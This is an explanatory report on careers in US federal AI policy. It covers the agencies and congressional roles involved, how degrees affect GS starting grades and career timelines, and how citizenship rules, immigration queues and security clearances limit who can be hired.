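# Credentials, security clearances and career timelines in US government AI policy work

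## What is government AI policy work, and who does it?

Government AI policy work means deciding what a government does about artificial intelligence and carrying it out. In the United States, the people who do this work draft bills, write and enforce regulations, test new AI models, control chip exports, and advise the officials who make the final decisions. Some work for Congress, the White House, or departments and agencies, and many work for outside organisations that lend or sell their staff's time to the government. This report covers the federal government, meaning Congress and the executive branch. States also pass AI laws (California and New York both have rules for the largest developers), but state jobs have their own entry routes and pace.

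People usually care about these jobs because of their reach. 80,000 Hours, in *AI policy in the US government*, points out that the federal government has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and over key parts of the chip supply chain. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers it thinks do a lot of good. It recommends this one, so it isn't neutral, though it also discusses at length the long hours, the low job security and the chance of making things worse.

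### What the work consists of

Only Congress can pass a binding national law, and it also sets a federal budget of roughly $6 trillion a year. Its staff do much of the drafting. A bill that deals only with AI will probably not pass, because stand-alone bills of any sort rarely do. *The US AI policy landscape*, a companion guide from 80,000 Hours, explains that most changes have to be attached to a bill Congress must pass anyway, such as the annual defence authorisation act. A staff member can spend a year drafting and negotiating a few paragraphs.

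Agencies then turn laws and presidential orders into practice, and their work is much more varied. At the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, which specify the goods American firms need permission to sell abroad, and to whom. For years that meant chips and the machines that make them, but in June 2026 Commerce used the same powers to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its day). A small centre elsewhere in Commerce tests American and foreign models for dangerous abilities, partly by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission have investigated companies for deceptive claims about "AI-powered" products. Programme managers hand out research money; the government spends about $200 billion a year on research across all fields.

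Much of the work is carrying out policy that somebody else has already made. For example, the executive order of June 2026 gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, 60 days to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, and gave other agencies 60 days for tasks on the secure release of frontier models (Federal Register, 2026). Civil servants then have to work out who qualifies, which budget pays and what happens when two agencies disagree. 80,000 Hours argues that this stage is often a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of good ideas. That sounds right, although it is a judgement with no measurement behind it.

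The opioid epidemic shows why a government needs people who keep watching a problem after a law passes. Congress passed major laws against the epidemic in 2016 and 2018, aimed mostly at prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022, in part because illegally made fentanyl had become the main driver. Better implementation might not have made those laws work, but someone had to notice that the problem had changed. The same need exists in AI policy, because AI changes faster than drug markets do.

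Advising is part of all this work. Members of Congress and senior officials cannot master every subject they vote or rule on, so they rely on people they trust. These advisers have a good deal of influence through memos, briefings and hallway conversations, and it doesn't always follow formal reporting lines.

### The kinds of job

Most federal employees are **civil servants**, career staff who stay in their jobs when the administration changes. Most civilian jobs are in the competitive service, which agencies fill by open application under Office of Personnel Management (OPM) rules. The rest are in the excepted service, where agencies may hire outside the standard procedure. Most white-collar staff are on the General Schedule (GS), a pay and rank scale that runs from GS-1 up to GS-15. The Senior Executive Service (SES) is above the GS. Its members, mostly career officials, work just below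 an agency's top political leadership. "Rising" in the civil service means climbing the GS grades and then, for a few, entering the SES.

The law requires agencies to hire and promote civil servants on merit and without regard to party, but some analysts argue that recent Trump administration policies have brought political vetting into the hiring of career staff. Career posts can also be unstable. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026.

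**Political appointees** get their jobs through the White House, and the president can dismiss them at any time. There are roughly 4,000 of them in an executive branch of about three million people. The posts are attractive because appointees set direction, while civil servants mostly carry it out. But they nearly always go to people who have ties to the party in power and have passed political vetting. The most senior appointees also need Senate confirmation. Appointees can expect to leave when the administration does, and many leave sooner.

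Appointees make up a much larger share of the staff in the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices loosely called the White House, where they number about 225 out of some 2,000. The rest are career officials. All of them have to advance the administration's policies, whatever their private views.

**Congressional staff** work either for a single member (personal staff) or for a committee (committee staff). Each member's office hires for itself and has its own culture and priorities, so insiders sometimes compare Congress to 535 small businesses. Personal staff cover many subjects and may deal with AI, farm policy and constituents' complaints in one afternoon. Committee staff specialise, and they tend to have more say over the text of bills because bills have to get through a committee. Staff commonly move from a personal office to a committee. Nearly all of these jobs are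 partisan, and staff can lose them when their boss loses an election or retires.

**Outside fellows** work in government offices for a limited time, often paid by another organisation. They do real tasks and make contacts. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government, runs several such programmes and in June 2026 opened one to move people into federal offices quickly for AI security work. OPM has run a comparable programme, Tech Force, from inside government since 2025. It was recruiting about 1,000 technologists for temporary federal jobs.

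**Contractors** do government work without being part of the government. RAND, a research organisation, is the best known, and a wider group of federally funded research centres does technical and policy analysis for agencies. Their staff answer to the contractor, and the work lasts as long as an agency wants to pay for it. Many people move between contractors and government over a career, for instance when their party loses the White House. People also work at think tanks while their party is out of power, and new administrations often recruit from think tanks that share their politics.

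### Which offices matter

The US government has no single AI department. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* is the most useful overview. Horizon staff wrote it in June 2026, just after the White House issued the executive order and a companion memorandum on national security. The table draws mainly on that survey, and its information on committees comes from 80,000 Hours.

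| Body | Main part in AI policy, mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| White House offices | The Chief of Staff, the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the budget office and the National Security Council coordinate agencies and shape presidential orders |
| Commerce | BIS runs export controls; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contains the model-testing centre |
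| Treasury | Protects the financial sector; leads a new clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws with AI's help |
| Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) | Buys and deploys military AI; writes the rules on autonomy in weapons |
| National Security Agency (NSA), within Defense | Decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to fall under the government's voluntary framework for early access |
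| Energy | Funds AI research; oversees 17 national laboratories, some with top supercomputers and classified facilities |
| Homeland Security | CISA defends civilian networks and advises operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure |
| Other intelligence agencies | Collect and analyse information on foreign AI |
| State | Works with allies on supply chains and on threats from foreign AI |
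| Congressional committees | Commerce, Judiciary, Armed Services, Intelligence and Appropriations in the Senate; their House counterparts, with Energy and Commerce and the Science Committee |

An office's formal power doesn't always match its influence on AI policy. The Office of the National Cyber Director has a few dozen staff, but according to press reports it led much of the drafting of the June order. The order gave no role to the National Security Council, traditionally the hub for such questions. The Appropriations Committees rarely come up in discussions of AI, but they control the money for every agency in the table. Defense has influence partly because it is such a large customer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the national security memorandum records agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on classified military networks.

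Anyone planning a career around the offices that now lead on AI policy should expect them to change. Horizon's staff noted that Treasury had almost no part in AI policy six months before they wrote. Then Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed bank regulators, and the Treasury Secretary became one of the most active people in the field. Today's leading offices reflect where AI's first big security shock came, which was in cyber, and other offices would probably be leading if it had come in biology.

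The testing centre at Commerce has been through the most upheaval. Until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump ordered agencies in September to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Xinhua, *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts*, 2026). The changes in leadership have been more significant than the new name. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

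By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two unnamed former officials said that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a similar report from The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear that politics will influence the test results. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. People also disagree about whether such testing belongs in an intelligence agency like the NSA or, as OpenAI and others have urged, in a civilian one.

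In October the president created a "Super Intelligence Force" above all of these bodies to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and OPM and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Horizon's survey was four months old by then, so it doesn't cover this new top layer.

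Horizon says some agencies with important tasks under the June directives have "only a small handful of FTEs on AI (if that)", where an FTE is one full-time post. It concludes that a single extra expert can noticeably widen what an office is able to do. Horizon was advertising a fellowship in the same article, and it did not name the agencies or give a count, so I am slightly cautious about its account. I still find it mostly credible because ABC News puts the testing centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

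### The problem of timing

Readers need two more terms to see why people argue about this career. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some stated level of capability, and a person with "short timelines" expects it within a few years. The stated level matters a lot, because two people who give the same date may have quite different systems in mind.

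80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influence on AI, because senior posts usually take a long time to reach. Most people who work in the White House get there after years in Congress, an agency or a think tank. Many forecasters expect very powerful AI soon. If they are right, a graduate who joins an agency now could reach a post with real authority only after the most important decisions have been made. The same graduate could instead go into technical alignment research, the scientific and engineering work of making AI systems reliably do what they should, though that field also has entry barriers.

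How much this should worry a newcomer depends on which tasks require authority. Issuing an export rule takes an official with the legal power to do so. Drafting the rule, or noticing that its technical threshold makes no sense, takes someone who knows the subject and already works there. In an office with two or three AI specialists, that person could be fairly junior. Timing also matters, because some policy changes are possible only during policy windows, short periods when events allow them. These windows don't follow anyone's promotion schedule, and a person still waiting for a start date when one opens will probably miss it.

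## Which degrees do these jobs require, and what does each cost in time?

For many people, the first delay is choosing to attend graduate school, which can take from nine months to six years. Most jobs don't require a graduate degree, though advice about Washington careers often makes it sound compulsory. Some employers prefer applicants who have one, and many senior people hold one.

### What the rules demand

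Federal law bars agencies from requiring a degree for a competitive-service job unless OPM has decided that the job involves scientific, technical or professional work that nobody could do without one. For most other jobs, people can qualify through education, experience or a mix of the two. A degree mainly changes the grade at which someone can start. OPM's *General Schedule Qualification Policies* (2022) sets out how much education is enough for each grade, and the last column of the table is derived from it.

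| Highest degree | Usual full-time length after a bachelor's | Starting grade with no experience | Earliest a colleague who started at GS-5 could qualify for that grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | None | GS-5, or GS-7 with good marks | Already there at GS-5; 1 year for GS-7 |
| Master's | 2 years | GS-9 | 2 years |
| Law degree, in non-attorney jobs that accept it | 3 years | GS-9 | 2 years |
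| Doctorate | 5 to 6 years | GS-11, or GS-12 in research posts | 3 years, or 4 for GS-12 |

Most professional and administrative jobs climb from GS-5 to 7, 9 and 11, and then one grade at a time. For each step, OPM normally asks for one year of experience at the level below. Someone who joins at GS-5 straight from college could therefore qualify for GS-9 after two years, which is exactly how long a master's takes. That is the fastest case, since managers don't have to promote anyone. Even so, a person who takes a master's only for the higher starting grade gains no time from it, and a person who takes a doctorate for that reason loses two or three years. (OPM proposed in May 2026 to abolish a separate 52-week waiting rule, but in OPM's *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026) the experience requirement stays.)

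Good undergraduate marks are a much quicker way to qualify for a higher starting grade. A graduate who has an average of 3.0 out of 4.0 or ranks in the top third of the class can enter many trainee jobs at GS-7.

Applicants need experience for jobs at GS-12 and above, whatever their degree, except for research posts at GS-12. The USAJOBS advert *Economist*, for the White House office that reviews regulations, covers GS-11 to GS-14 and pays from $85,447 to $187,093. On OPM's general scale, a new PhD could qualify at the bottom of that range, and a new master's graduate would normally fall just short. The required experience can come from outside government. OPM judges it by the work rather than by job title or salary, so a year at an AI company can count if the work was difficult enough.

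OPM accepts coursework only if it directly reflects the skills the job needs, so a master's in an unrelated field may not raise the starting grade. People with foreign degrees usually need a private evaluation service to confirm that the degree matches an American one. Students can apply up to nine months before they finish their degree.

Attorneys are the main exception. The law forbids OPM to set requirements for them, as OPM's *Qualification Standards Operating Manual* (1994) explains, so each agency sets its own, usually in the excepted service. 80,000 Hours' *Should you go to law school in the US* notes that anyone who gives professional legal advice generally needs a law degree and admission to the bar, the state licence to practise. That includes the attorney-advisers who help agencies write and defend regulations, but not everyone who works on regulations.

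Degree requirements for technical jobs are less consistent. The government sorts its jobs into "series", each with its own standard. When the first Trump administration began loosening degree requirements, computer science was among the series that would keep one, according to Government Executive (2020). But the new standards for technology staff, including information technology managers, have no degree requirement, according to Nextgov's *OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards* (2026). *Director System Operations*, a standard posted by the federal energy regulator (FERC), shows that the general series for administrative and programme jobs doesn't have one either. Two people who do similar work on AI could easily be in different series. OPM also plans to keep publishing revised standards until September 2027, according to Hinton (2026), in *Modernization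 and Consolidation of Occupational Series*, so the job advert is more reliable than any general guide.

None of this applies to Congress, where each office hires for itself.

### What employers prefer

A person can meet the minimum requirements for a job and still have little chance of getting it. Agencies may rank applicants higher for useful skills beyond the minimum, although they can't reject anyone just for lacking those skills. If most other applicants have a master's, someone with a bachelor's and no policy experience will probably struggle.

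80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* says think tanks and the executive branch care more about credentials than Congress does. But it warns that people often move between these employers, so someone doing well in Congress without a graduate degree may have trouble leaving. The guide calls this degree inflation and says it is probably bad for society. It draws on the experience of people who have worked in Washington for several years, some background reading, and conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals. These people should know what hiring managers say they want, but are less likely to know how much a degree affects who gets hired.

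Work experience can also serve as a credential. In its advice on government AI jobs, 80,000 Hours says that work in industry or technical research is often more valuable than a generic policy background, because it shows that someone understands the technology.

### What each degree offers

A **policy master's** usually takes two academic years, with an internship in the summer between them. The shortest programs take nine months, and many Washington universities hold evening classes so that students can keep their jobs. Public policy degrees tend to include more economics, statistics and management, while degrees in international affairs or security studies include more history and military affairs. Students in both learn how to write policy memos, which are quite different from academic essays, and how budgets, bills and agencies work. Much of this is hard for outsiders to pick up because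 they don't know which parts matter.

The contacts students make may be more useful than the classes, because employers fill many policy jobs through people they already know, and many teachers at the main Washington schools also work in policy. Some internships and fellowships take only graduate students. Admission is fairly easy by the standards of graduate school, with acceptance rates of roughly 15% to 50% at the top programmes.

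Tuition at private universities in Washington can run to tens of thousands of dollars a year, and full-time students also give up a salary. The average employee in a House member's office earned $56,340 in 2019, according to the *2019 House of Representatives Compensation and Diversity Study Report*. Two years away from a job like that would cost about $113,000 in pay, before tuition. Studying in the evenings avoids most of this loss. 80,000 Hours prefers this degree to the alternatives for most people, but advises working for one to three years first rather than drifting into it straight after college.

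A **law degree** takes three years full-time, and students should expect to study 50 or more hours a week. Top schools charge up to $70,000 a year, or $210,000 in total at full price. Law students learn to predict legal obstacles to a policy, such as a court blocking it or an agency lacking the power to act. This is useful in AI policy, where agencies often apply old powers to a new technology. Attorney posts require the degree, and 80,000 Hours says some competitive policy jobs favour people who have one even when the advert doesn't ask for it.

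The same guide makes a strong case against law school. Most law graduates end up practising law, including, anecdotally, many who meant to go into policy. Loans push people towards corporate firms, and burnout is common. Government employers help only a little with the debt. In 2019 about a quarter of House legislative directors, who run a member's policy team, received help with student loans, averaging $687 a month. At that rate a debt of $210,000 would take more than 25 years to clear, even without interest. 80,000 Hours recommends law school only "sometimes", for people with a clear plan for using the degree.

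**Technical master's or doctorate.** A technical master's typically takes two years and is harder to combine with a job than a policy master's. An American doctorate often takes five or six years. Technical doctoral students usually get a stipend and pay no tuition, so the main drawback is the time it takes. Someone who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 would finish in 2032 or 2033.

These degrees teach people to do research and judge whether technical claims are true, which are skills an office that tests AI models needs. They count for more than other degrees in federal research posts, where even a master's can be enough for GS-11. Some think tanks also prefer a doctorate or a law degree to a master's. But 80,000 Hours doesn't generally recommend a technical PhD "for the sake of getting into policy", and the number of years it takes supports that advice. The advice is different for someone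 who already has the doctorate or is a year from finishing it, because they have already spent most of that time.

**No graduate degree.** People who take this route can start work at once, without spending time or money on a degree. It works best in Congress and in campaigning organisations. They may get stuck later, when a think tank or an agency compares them with applicants who have graduate degrees, but they can still go to graduate school at 27. By working first, they also find out whether they like policy before they pay for a degree in it.

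### What people in these jobs hold

In 2017, about 16% of congressional staff in Washington, excluding interns and fellows, had a law degree and about 30% had a master's, according to a survey cited by 80,000 Hours. The numbers probably come from LegBranch's *Congressional Capacity Survey*, which went to 8,485 people between August and November 2017 and got 441 replies (about 5%). People with graduate degrees may be more willing to fill in an academic questionnaire, in which case the true shares were lower.

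The House surveyed all 10,356 of its staff in July 2019, and about half answered, a much better response rate than the 2017 survey's. A bachelor's was the highest degree for 53.3% of respondents and a master's for 19.8%, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *2019 Compensation and Diversity Study Report* (2019). The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the House figures include staff in members' home districts, who do less policy work, and count only each person's highest degree.

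The breakdown by job in members' offices is more interesting:

| Job, 2019 | Typical degree | Average pay | Average years in the House | Average years in the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief of staff or deputy | Bachelor's | $135,703 | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Legislative director or deputy | Bachelor's | $84,929 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Counsel | Law degree | $69,031 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The person who ran a member's whole office typically had only a bachelor's degree. The counsel figures come from 51 people, so they are less precise than the others.

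Law degrees are common at the top of the executive branch. At least eight of the fifteen departments had a secretary with one in the 2021–2025 Cabinet, based on the members 80,000 Hours names. These secretaries were political appointees, and six of the eight had previously held elected office, so their careers are weak evidence of how civil servants advance. Below Cabinet level, the government employed nearly 42,000 practising lawyers in September 2021, most of whom needed the degree to do their job.

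### Does the degree cause the promotion?

As a quick check on whether graduate degrees matter, 80,000 Hours suggests looking up where some senior policymakers you admire studied. They will probably have graduate degrees, but this check leaves out people who took the same degrees and stayed junior. Ambitious people also tend to collect degrees, so senior people would have a lot of them even if the degrees didn't help their careers.

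A better check compares senior people with their colleagues. In 2008, 46% of Senate chiefs of staff held a master's or other professional degree, according to Roll Call's *Dashboard* (2008). Among all Washington staff in 2017, at most 46% had a law degree or a master's, based on adding the two figures, and fewer if some people had both. The comparison is loose because the surveys are nine years apart and cover different groups, and graduate degrees may have become more common in between. But if running a Senate office nearly required a graduate degree, much more than 46% of chiefs of staff should have had one.

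The House figures show the same pattern. Legislative directors with bachelor's degrees earned about $16,000 more than counsels with law degrees, and had been in the House about four years longer. Experience seems to explain much of the pay gap, but averages from a single survey can't rule out that counsels would earn more than the directors after the same number of years.

A survey of credentials may also not show whether staff earned their degrees before or after they were hired. Staff commonly study part-time while they keep their jobs, as Roll Call's *One Foot in Congress, the Other in Grad School* (2018) describes. One interviewee, Claire Viall, was a senior legislative assistant who had just finished a master's in public policy and had sometimes missed class because of late votes. A survey of her office afterwards would have recorded a fairly senior person with a master's, but not how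 much of her career came before the degree.

Some of the effect is real. A law degree lets people into attorney jobs, and a doctorate raises the starting grade for research. Graduate school also introduces people to future colleagues, which could matter for decades. Outside those cases, a degree may work mostly as a signal that somebody is clever and persistent. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, seems to agree. He told Bloomberg Law (*Trump Team Scraps College Degrees for Hundreds of Federal Jobs*, 2026) that he wants agencies to look for real demonstrations of merit and stop relying on "proxies for merit". He has an interest in promoting this policy, and employers can keep valuing degrees long after their personnel office tells them not to.

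The claim that senior posts need a graduate degree looks false for Congress and is probably exaggerated for agencies and think tanks. A degree likely helps in agencies and think tanks, but less than a list of senior officials' degrees would suggest. Measuring the effect properly would mean following people with similar marks and work experience who were admitted to the same programmes, and comparing those who enrolled with those who declined.

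### Two people aged 22

Suppose Ruth and Dan finish college in the same summer, both hoping to work on AI policy. Ruth goes to law school, and Dan gets a junior job in a House member's office. Here is roughly where each could be five years later, using the 2019 pay figures and ignoring the months spent on job searches and federal hiring.

| At age 27 | Ruth, law school first | Dan, work first |
|---|---|---|
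| Time in policy work | Up to 2 years | Up to 5 years |
| Credentials | Law degree, probably bar admission | Bachelor's, perhaps a part-time master's |
| Plausible House job | Counsel, at about $69,000 | Policy aide, or legislative director at about $85,000 |
| Money | Up to $210,000 of tuition, two years' pay | Five years' pay, no new debt unless he studies |
| Jobs closed to the other | Attorney posts and private legal practice | None formally, though he has better contacts in Congress |

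Dan's chances of becoming a legislative director by 27 are better than they might sound. The directors in the 2019 survey had been in the House for 6.7 years on average and in their current post for 2.1, so they typically took the post after about four and a half years. That average leaves out staff who quit or were never promoted. But Dan can do useful work before he gets that far. Most congressional staff who manage a policy portfolio have only one or two years of experience on Capitol Hill, according to LegBranch's *Congressional Brain Drain*, so he could be handling AI for his boss while Ruth is still studying.

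The gap would be smaller if both had wanted to join the civil service. If Dan had joined an agency at GS-5 and won every promotion as early as possible, he could qualify for GS-13 at the five-year mark. Ruth could enter at GS-9 after law school and qualify for GS-12 by then. She would be one grade behind, but she could move into an attorney post, which Dan would need a law degree to take.

Ruth has more protection if things go wrong. Dan's job depends on his boss's re-election, and he may tire of it. About 65% of congressional staff in the LegBranch surveys planned to leave Congress within five years. A law degree is useful in any city and under any administration. If Ruth wants to write regulations or argue about an agency's legal powers, she has probably chosen well.

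For most other kinds of AI policy work, Dan's choice looks better, mainly because it is easier to reverse. He can still go to law school at 27, with savings and a clearer idea of why he wants to. Ruth can't get back the three years she spends there, and for someone who expects the important decisions on AI to come within that time, those years are the biggest sacrifice.

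## Can people who are not US citizens do this work?

Most federal AI policy jobs are closed to people who are not US citizens, and getting citizenship may take ten years or more. Jobs in Congress open up somewhat earlier, because it can hire many permanent residents (people with a "green card", which lets them live and work in the US indefinitely). Think tanks can hire anyone who has permission to work in the US.

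### Agency jobs

Only citizens and nationals can hold competitive-service jobs. Nationals who aren't citizens are rare, and most of them come from American Samoa. The rule comes from *Executive Order 11935* (Ford, 1976), and the *Citizenship* section of the Code of Federal Regulations still uses almost identical wording.

The Civil Service Commission, OPM's predecessor, had its own ban on non-citizens until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1976. The Court objected mainly that an agency responsible for an efficient civil service should not make immigration policy. It left open whether the president could impose the same ban. President Ford did so three months later, and his letter to Congress, printed in the Federal Register's *Citizenship Requirements for Federal Employment* (1976), refers to the ruling. Opponents challenged the order, arguing that Ford lacked the power to issue it and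 that it violated due process (Barnes, *Mow Sun Wong v. K Campbell*), but they lost. Since the ban rests on a presidential order, a later president could loosen it without asking Congress.

OPM can make exceptions but rarely does. The hiring agency normally has to show that no qualified citizen is available, according to OPM's *Do I have to be a US citizen to apply*. Under a Department of Commerce bulletin (2023), a manager must document the recruitment effort and explain why each of the other applicants was unsuitable. The department's personnel director, its security office and OPM must then approve the hire. The new employee still can't have significant responsibility for management, which the bulletin defines to include "policy formulation". A non-citizen could perhaps test models at Commerce, but could not take charge of policy on how to respond to the results. The bulletin seems to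 date from fiscal 2007, so some of the steps may have changed.

Ford's order doesn't cover the excepted service. A different rule does, and it applies to Congress as well.

### The yearly rule on pay

Every year Congress attaches a provision, Section 704, to a spending bill. It forbids the government to pay employees based in the continental United States unless they belong to one of four groups. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) text for fiscal 2026 lists them:

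- citizens
- permanent residents who are seeking citizenship
- refugees and people with asylum who have formally declared that they intend to become permanent residents and then citizens
- others who owe allegiance to the United States, meaning non-citizen nationals

Under the immigration law that Section 704 cites, permanent residents don't count as "seeking citizenship" if they fail to apply within six months of becoming eligible. Someone who got a green card last year can therefore qualify, but someone who has had one for ten years and never applied generally can't. Non-citizens in the second and third groups must sign a sworn statement before they start, and signing a false one is a felony.

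The provision has exceptions for temporary translators, emergency field work of up to 60 days and some foreign firefighters, none of which helps an AI specialist much. Other laws can also override it, and one exempts the Defense Department, although many of the department's AI policy jobs need a security clearance.

The second and third groups may soon disappear. *General Provisions Government-Wide* (2026), the White House's proposed text for fiscal 2027, would keep only citizens and people who owe allegiance. A draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would keep all four groups. Congress hadn't settled the matter when it passed a stopgap that funds the government until 11 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Stopgaps normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the four groups should survive at least until then. Both proposals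 would also protect anyone who is already a government employee when the act becomes law, so a permanent resident with an offer from a congressional office has a good reason to start soon.

### Jobs in Congress

Ford's order doesn't apply to Congress, so Section 704 is the main legal barrier there. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Positions with Other House Organizations* lists membership in one of the four groups as a condition for any paid job in a House office. A Senate job notice reposted by OpenJobs AI has the same list. The Library of Congress, whose research service writes briefings for members, also uses it.

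A permanent resident can therefore help draft a national AI law, but can't normally take an entry-level job at the agency that will carry it out. Permanent residents also generally can't take staff jobs that involve classified material, such as those on the intelligence committees, because those jobs require clearances. Individual offices may also prefer citizens, and nobody seems to have counted how many permanent residents they hire.

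| Status | Competitive-service job | Paid job in Congress | Access to classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen, including dual citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes, if vetting goes well |
| Permanent resident seeking citizenship | Rare exceptions | Yes, under the fiscal 2026 rule | Limited access at most |
| Refugee or person with asylum who has made the declaration | Rare exceptions | Yes, under the fiscal 2026 rule | Limited access at most |
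| Worker on a temporary visa | Almost never | No | Limited access at most |

### Clearances and foreign ties

A security clearance is a formal finding that a person may see classified information. Only US citizens can get one, and a government agency has to sponsor them for a job that requires one. The government wants to know whether an applicant is loyal and whether a foreign state could pressure them. Citizens have a legal duty of allegiance to the United States, though citizenship doesn't prove that they are loyal or safe from foreign pressure.

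Non-citizens can sometimes get a narrower permission called a Limited Access Authorization. President Clinton's 1995 order on classified information lets agencies grant this to foreigners with special expertise when there is a compelling need. The access covers one project or contract, and it can't include anything the US would refuse to share with the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to check the last ten years of the person's life. A British specialist might qualify, but a Chinese one almost certainly wouldn't. The authorization also doesn't cover Top Secret information, so it's a poor basis for a career in national security policy.

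The rules are much kinder to people who are already citizens, and many applicants don't realise this. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, a guide that RAND researchers wrote for the government, correct several common errors:

- **Dual citizenship** doesn't disqualify anyone, whichever country is involved.
- **Foreign passports** can stay in the drawer. Some agencies made people destroy or surrender them before 2017, but the government-wide standards no longer ask for this. Willingness to renounce the other citizenship can still help if an investigator doubts where someone's loyalties lie.
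- **Travel and family abroad** don't lead to automatic rejection, because there is no blacklist of countries.
- **Naturalised relatives and friends** don't count as foreign nationals on the vetting form, and neither do people who hold US citizenship alongside another.

Applicants have to list foreigners with whom they have close or continuing contact, which can include their parents. Leaving someone out is often riskier than the relationship itself. Large investments or property abroad can also raise concerns.

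Having foreign relatives doesn't automatically disqualify applicants, but it can still count against them. Officials judge each case as a whole, and agencies can add stricter requirements. Officials may also consider US relations with the relatives' country, so two people with otherwise identical family ties could get different decisions if one family lives in Canada and the other in China. Walsh and colleagues explain the standards but don't say how often people with foreign relatives fail to meet them.

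Some agencies, such as the CIA, have extra rules. According to the CIA's *Careers Overview*, it accepts dual citizens, but people who are naturalising can apply only once they become citizens. If an applicant is married to, engaged to or living with a non-citizen, the partner must go through security checks and agree to become a citizen.

### Three classmates

The usual route to citizenship is a temporary visa, then a green card, then naturalisation, which normally requires five years as a permanent resident. The law caps the share of employment-based green cards that can go to people born in any one country at about 7%, so people born in India and China face long queues. Even a Canadian citizen born in Delhi generally waits in the Indian queue.

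Suppose three people, born in France, China and India, finish the same American doctorate in machine learning in summer 2027, aged 28. The table uses the queues in the State Department's visa bulletin for October 2025, and assumes a year to prepare and file a green card petition and six months for the citizenship application.

| Years needed | Born in France | Born in China | Born in India |
|---|---|---|---|
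| Preparing and filing the petition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting for a green card, in the category for advanced degrees | 2 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Living in the US as a permanent resident | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Applying for citizenship | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **8.5** | **11** | **19** |
| Total in the category for leading researchers | 6.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

On the slower route, the French friend could apply for an agency job in early 2036, the Chinese friend in 2038 and the Indian friend in 2046, at age 47. Federal hiring and vetting would then take more time. Jobs in Congress would open to each of them five and a half years earlier, if Section 704 stays as it is.

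These totals are rough because the bulletin shows how long people now at the front of the queue have waited, and someone joining today could wait more or less time. The researcher category would greatly shorten the Indian friend's wait, but it requires a strong record of publications or awards, which many new graduates don't have. Starting the petition during the doctorate could save a year or more. Marrying a US citizen shortens the process most, because spouses don't have to wait in the queue and can usually naturalise after three years. Political decisions can also lengthen the process. In December 2025, for example, the immigration service paused applications from nationals of 19 countries, including Iran.

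Even the French friend would become a citizen well after many forecasters expect transformative AI. Waiting for citizenship before joining an agency is a bad plan for newly arrived researchers who also expect transformative AI soon.

### How much of the expert pool this excludes

The best-known evidence comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked the origins of researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China, 37% in the United States and the remaining quarter elsewhere. Roughly 63% had therefore taken their first degree outside the United States before moving there.

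The share of people the rules exclude as non-citizens is probably well below 63%, but still large. Some of the 63% have since become citizens, while some of the 37% were foreign students at American universities. The figures are also four years old and cover people who publish research, and many good policy staff have never written a machine learning paper.

The rules affect younger researchers most. A Chinese-born professor who arrived in 2005 has had time to naturalise, but a Chinese-born student who graduated in 2024 almost certainly hasn't. Recent graduates are also the most likely to accept a junior government salary, and they often know the newest methods best.

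### Is the rule a good idea?

The security argument for requiring citizenship is fairly strong for some jobs. AI policy staff may learn which software flaws a new model has found, or which chips the government plans to restrict next. A foreign government would value both, and it can put pressure on staff by threatening relatives who live within its reach. Investigators also find it hard to check someone's past in a country that won't cooperate.

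In the 1976 case, the government also argued that a general ban saves it from having to decide which jobs are sensitive, and gives noncitizens a reason to naturalise. Both arguments seem weak for AI specialists. The government already classifies jobs by sensitivity when it decides who needs a clearance, and people in a 12-year queue can't naturalise sooner just because they have more reason to.

People who want more exceptions can point to the Manhattan Project. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. But the project also admitted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs had become a British citizen by then, so Britain's citizenship test didn't keep him out, though careful vetting of individuals might have.

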